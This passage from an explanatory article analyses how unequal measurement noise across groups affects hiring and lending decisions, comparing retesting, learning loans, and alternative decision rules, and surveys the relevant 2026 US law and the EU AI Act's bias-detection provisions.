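The two goals can differ greatly, as the running example shows. Suppose three more tests of one person cost the employer 0.1, in the same units as quality, and the hiring threshold is 1. For someone in the noisier group with an estimate of 1, the extra tests are worth 0.22 to the employer, because they could easily change the decision. For someone with an estimate of 0 or 2, they are worth only 0.007. An employer that wants the most benefit therefore retests only the 13% of the noisier group with scores between about 1.4 and 2.6. By the same reasoning, it retests 5% of the better-measured group.

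This policy raises the noisier group's selection rate from 7.9% to only 9.2%, compared with 13.3% in the other group. A person of quality 2 now has a 71% chance of selection in the noisier group and a 96% chance in the better-measured one. Many able people in the noisier group had first scores so low that the employer never retests them. Retesting everyone in the group would find them, but it would gain the employer only 0.034 per person at a cost of 0.1.

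Cai and colleagues have the better argument when every dollar spent on measurement would otherwise go to someone in need. The case for equal error rates is stronger when the decision-maker is a profitable firm and the people it wrongly rejects bear most of the loss. The employer's calculation leaves out what a job is worth to an able applicant, and including it would justify more testing. A guaranteed minimum benefit could also lead to more testing, but someone has to set the minimum, and the algorithm provides no basis for choosing it.

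### Lending in order to learn

Sometimes the only way to find out whether people will repay is to lend to them. A loan to someone with a thin file adds a record to the lender's training data and makes that person's next application less noisy.

Suppose 80% of thin-file applicants always repay and 20% never do. The lender earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 60 on a default, so the average first loan loses 4. But the lender can then offer a second loan only to those who repaid, which earns an average of 8 per original applicant. Over two rounds, the lender makes a net profit of 4 per original applicant.

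That calculation holds only if the good borrowers come back. If the lender reports their payments to a credit bureau, competitors can see who is reliable and offer them cheaper loans. The first lender then bears the loss while borrowers and other lenders get the benefit. If it keeps the payment records to itself, it can recover its costs, but other lenders still see a thin credit file. Lenders may therefore make too few of these loans, which is an argument for a public subsidy or a shared guarantee fund.

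A lender could instead charge more for the first loan. To break even, it would have to earn 15 on each repaid loan instead of 10, so the reliable members of the noisier group would pay for their own measurement. Borrowers who default would still be left with a debt they cannot afford and a worse credit record. Making the first loan smaller would reduce all of these losses. A loan one-tenth the size would cost the lender only 0.4 on average, but this approach works only if people who repay small loans also repay large ones.

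### What extra data costs the people measured

Collecting more data about one group also makes more work for the people in it. In the running example, they sit four tests while everyone else sits one, and some will give up. If more than 40% of the noisier group drop out, regardless of ability, the employer will select fewer of them than it did with a single test. Delay matters too, for example when a mortgage applicant needs an answer before the seller accepts another offer.

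Some of the most informative data are also the most private. Bank records can help a lender judge someone with no credit history, but they also show where that person shops, worships and seeks medical care. A lender with continuing access can monitor the borrower long after the decision. People who already face more scrutiny from public agencies may reasonably see this as surveillance, even if it would improve their chances of getting a loan.

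Better data can also reduce those chances. At a threshold of −1 in the running example, four measurements would lower the noisier group's selection rate from 92.1% to 86.8%. A court that detains only people who appear unusually dangerous might detain more members of a group after gathering more data on them.

Letting people refuse to share their data protects them less than it seems to. Suppose Cai and colleagues' eight applicants can choose whether to share their payment records. Three of the four good applicants agree, one refuses for privacy, and the four bad ones refuse because the records would count against them. The average loan to someone who refuses is now worth $200, down from $500 before the lender offered the choice. The good applicant who refused looks worse without having changed anything. A rule against penalizing refusal would help, but lenders could easily break it without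 anyone noticing.

### Changing the rule instead of the data

Decision-makers can also adjust how they use the data they have. The table compares these remedies with better measurement in the running example. The better-measured group's selection rate is 13.2% under every policy except withholding information.

| Policy | Selection rate in noisier group | Chance of selection at quality 2 | Chance of selection at quality 0 |
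|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off of 1.25 on the raw score | 18.8% | 77% | 10.6% |
| Group-specific weights, same threshold | 7.9% | 50% | 2.3% |
| Group-specific thresholds that equalize selection rates | 13.2% | 66% | 5.7% |
| Information withheld until both groups are equally noisy | 7.9% | 50% | 2.3% |
| Four measurements, half of the noise shared | 10.1% | 68% | 2.0% |
| Four independent measurements | 13.2% | 93% | 0.6% |

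Group-specific weights give the most accurate estimates that a single score allows, but they disadvantage able members of the noisier group. A lower threshold for that group restores its selection rate, though partly by selecting more people whose scores are high only by luck. Withholding information makes the groups equal by cutting the better-measured group's selection rate to 7.9%. Only taking extra measurements leads to both selecting more of the able people and rejecting more of the others. However, changing the rule costs almost nothing and, if the law allows it, can serve until better measurements are available.

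### What US law permits

Under US law, much depends on whether a decision-maker treats people differently because of their group or because of the state of their data. The table gives the likely federal position in December 2026.

| Remedy | Credit | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Better measurement of everyone | Permitted | Permitted |
| Extra measurement of people with little or unclear data | Permitted, unless it is an intentional proxy for a protected trait | Probably permitted on the same condition |
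| Extra measurement of one race or sex only | Prohibited | Almost certainly prohibited |
| Different weights or thresholds by race or sex | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Withholding information about one race or sex | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other traits in any aspect of a credit transaction. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau revised its detailed regulation under the Act in April 2026. The revised version, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), allows credit-scoring systems to use age as a variable but no other protected trait, and age may not count against an elderly applicant. Lenders may use neutral criteria unless they intend them as proxies to favor or disfavor a protected group.

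A lender may ask everyone with a thin file for bank records, even if most of those people are minorities. The legal risk is fairly low if the lender chose thin files because its score predicts poorly for them. But if it chose them to approve more minority applicants, someone could call the criterion a proxy for minority status.

The same revision restricts lending to learn. For-profit lenders may no longer use race or sex to select participants for special purpose credit programs, which the act allows for groups that lenders would otherwise turn away. A program for people with thin files remains possible, because the CFPB still gives as an example a program for people who have little credit experience or whose past lenders do not report to credit bureaus. However, Volkova (2026) reports in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* that seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance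 that had encouraged special purpose credit programs.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter test results by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Employers therefore cannot use group-specific weights or thresholds for tests, even when these would make selection more accurate. They also cannot rank each group separately to satisfy a quota, the remedy that raised average quality in Emelianov and colleagues' model.

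### Disparate impact and the incentive to measure better

None of these rules requires anyone to improve a noisy test. The pressure to do so has come mainly from disparate-impact law, which allows people to challenge a neutral practice that disproportionately harms one group and lacks a sufficient justification. Under Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer does so, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would reduce the disparity. A less noisy test is an obvious candidate for such an alternative.

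Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a statute. The agencies have since narrowed the law where they could. Under the CFPB's revision, the credit act does not recognize disparate-impact claims. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August 2026, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

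For employers, the main document is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law from within the Justice Department. It concludes that aptitude tests and SAT scores are presumptively job-related and that only irrational or arbitrary practices should create liability. A worker would also have to prove that an alternative is equally effective. The employer's test in the opening example would probably pass this standard, since it has some predictive value for women, though not much. A better test could count as an equally effective alternative, but the employer might object to its cost.

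Under the opinion, neutral changes also count as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that buys a more accurate test to hire more women or minorities might therefore have to defend its motive, though it faces little legal risk if it buys the test to hire better workers.

Much of the law here is unsettled. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's selection guidelines tell employers how to show that a test with unequal results is valid. According to Ogletree, an employment law firm, the commission planned to finish withdrawing them in November 2026, effective January 2027.

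In credit, the CFPB's revised rule takes effect on July 21, 2026, and it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes a lawsuit that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed in October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it is the second suit against the rule. In the meantime, mortgage applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act allows them.

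Unequal noise is also becoming harder for outsiders to detect. To compare a signal's accuracy across groups, a researcher must know who belongs to which group. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarizes a May 2026 rule that removed prices, reasons for denial and detailed racial categories from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. The employment commission has voted 2 to 1 for a proposal to end employers' demographic reports. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the dissenting commissioner, Kotagal, said employers would still need such data for validation studies and for analyzing disparities. Lenders may still collect information about protected characteristics to test themselves, but they have less reason to do so if nobody can sue over what they find.

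### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes most AI systems for credit scoring, hiring and admission to education as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to use data that are representative enough for the purpose and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also look for biases likely to lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them.

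To find such biases, a provider may need data on people's ethnicity or health, which EU data protection law normally forbids it to process. The act makes an exception when processing these data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access to the data, may not share them, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. Sex and age are not in this specially protected category, so a provider does not need the exception to compare a model's accuracy for men and women.

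These duties were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. It also proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to organizations that use a system someone else built. The original exception covers only providers, so a bank that buys a scoring model could not rely on it to check whether the model is noisier for the bank's own minority applicants.

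The act does not define bias, so it is unclear whether a signal counts as biased if it is right on average but noisier for one group. It probably does if the noise leads to discriminatory decisions. A provider could then use ethnicity to find the problem and choose better features for everyone. The exception does not allow a lender or employer to use ethnicity to decide about an individual. EU equality law generally forbids that as direct discrimination, with limited room for positive action, so group-specific weights and thresholds are hard to defend in Europe too.
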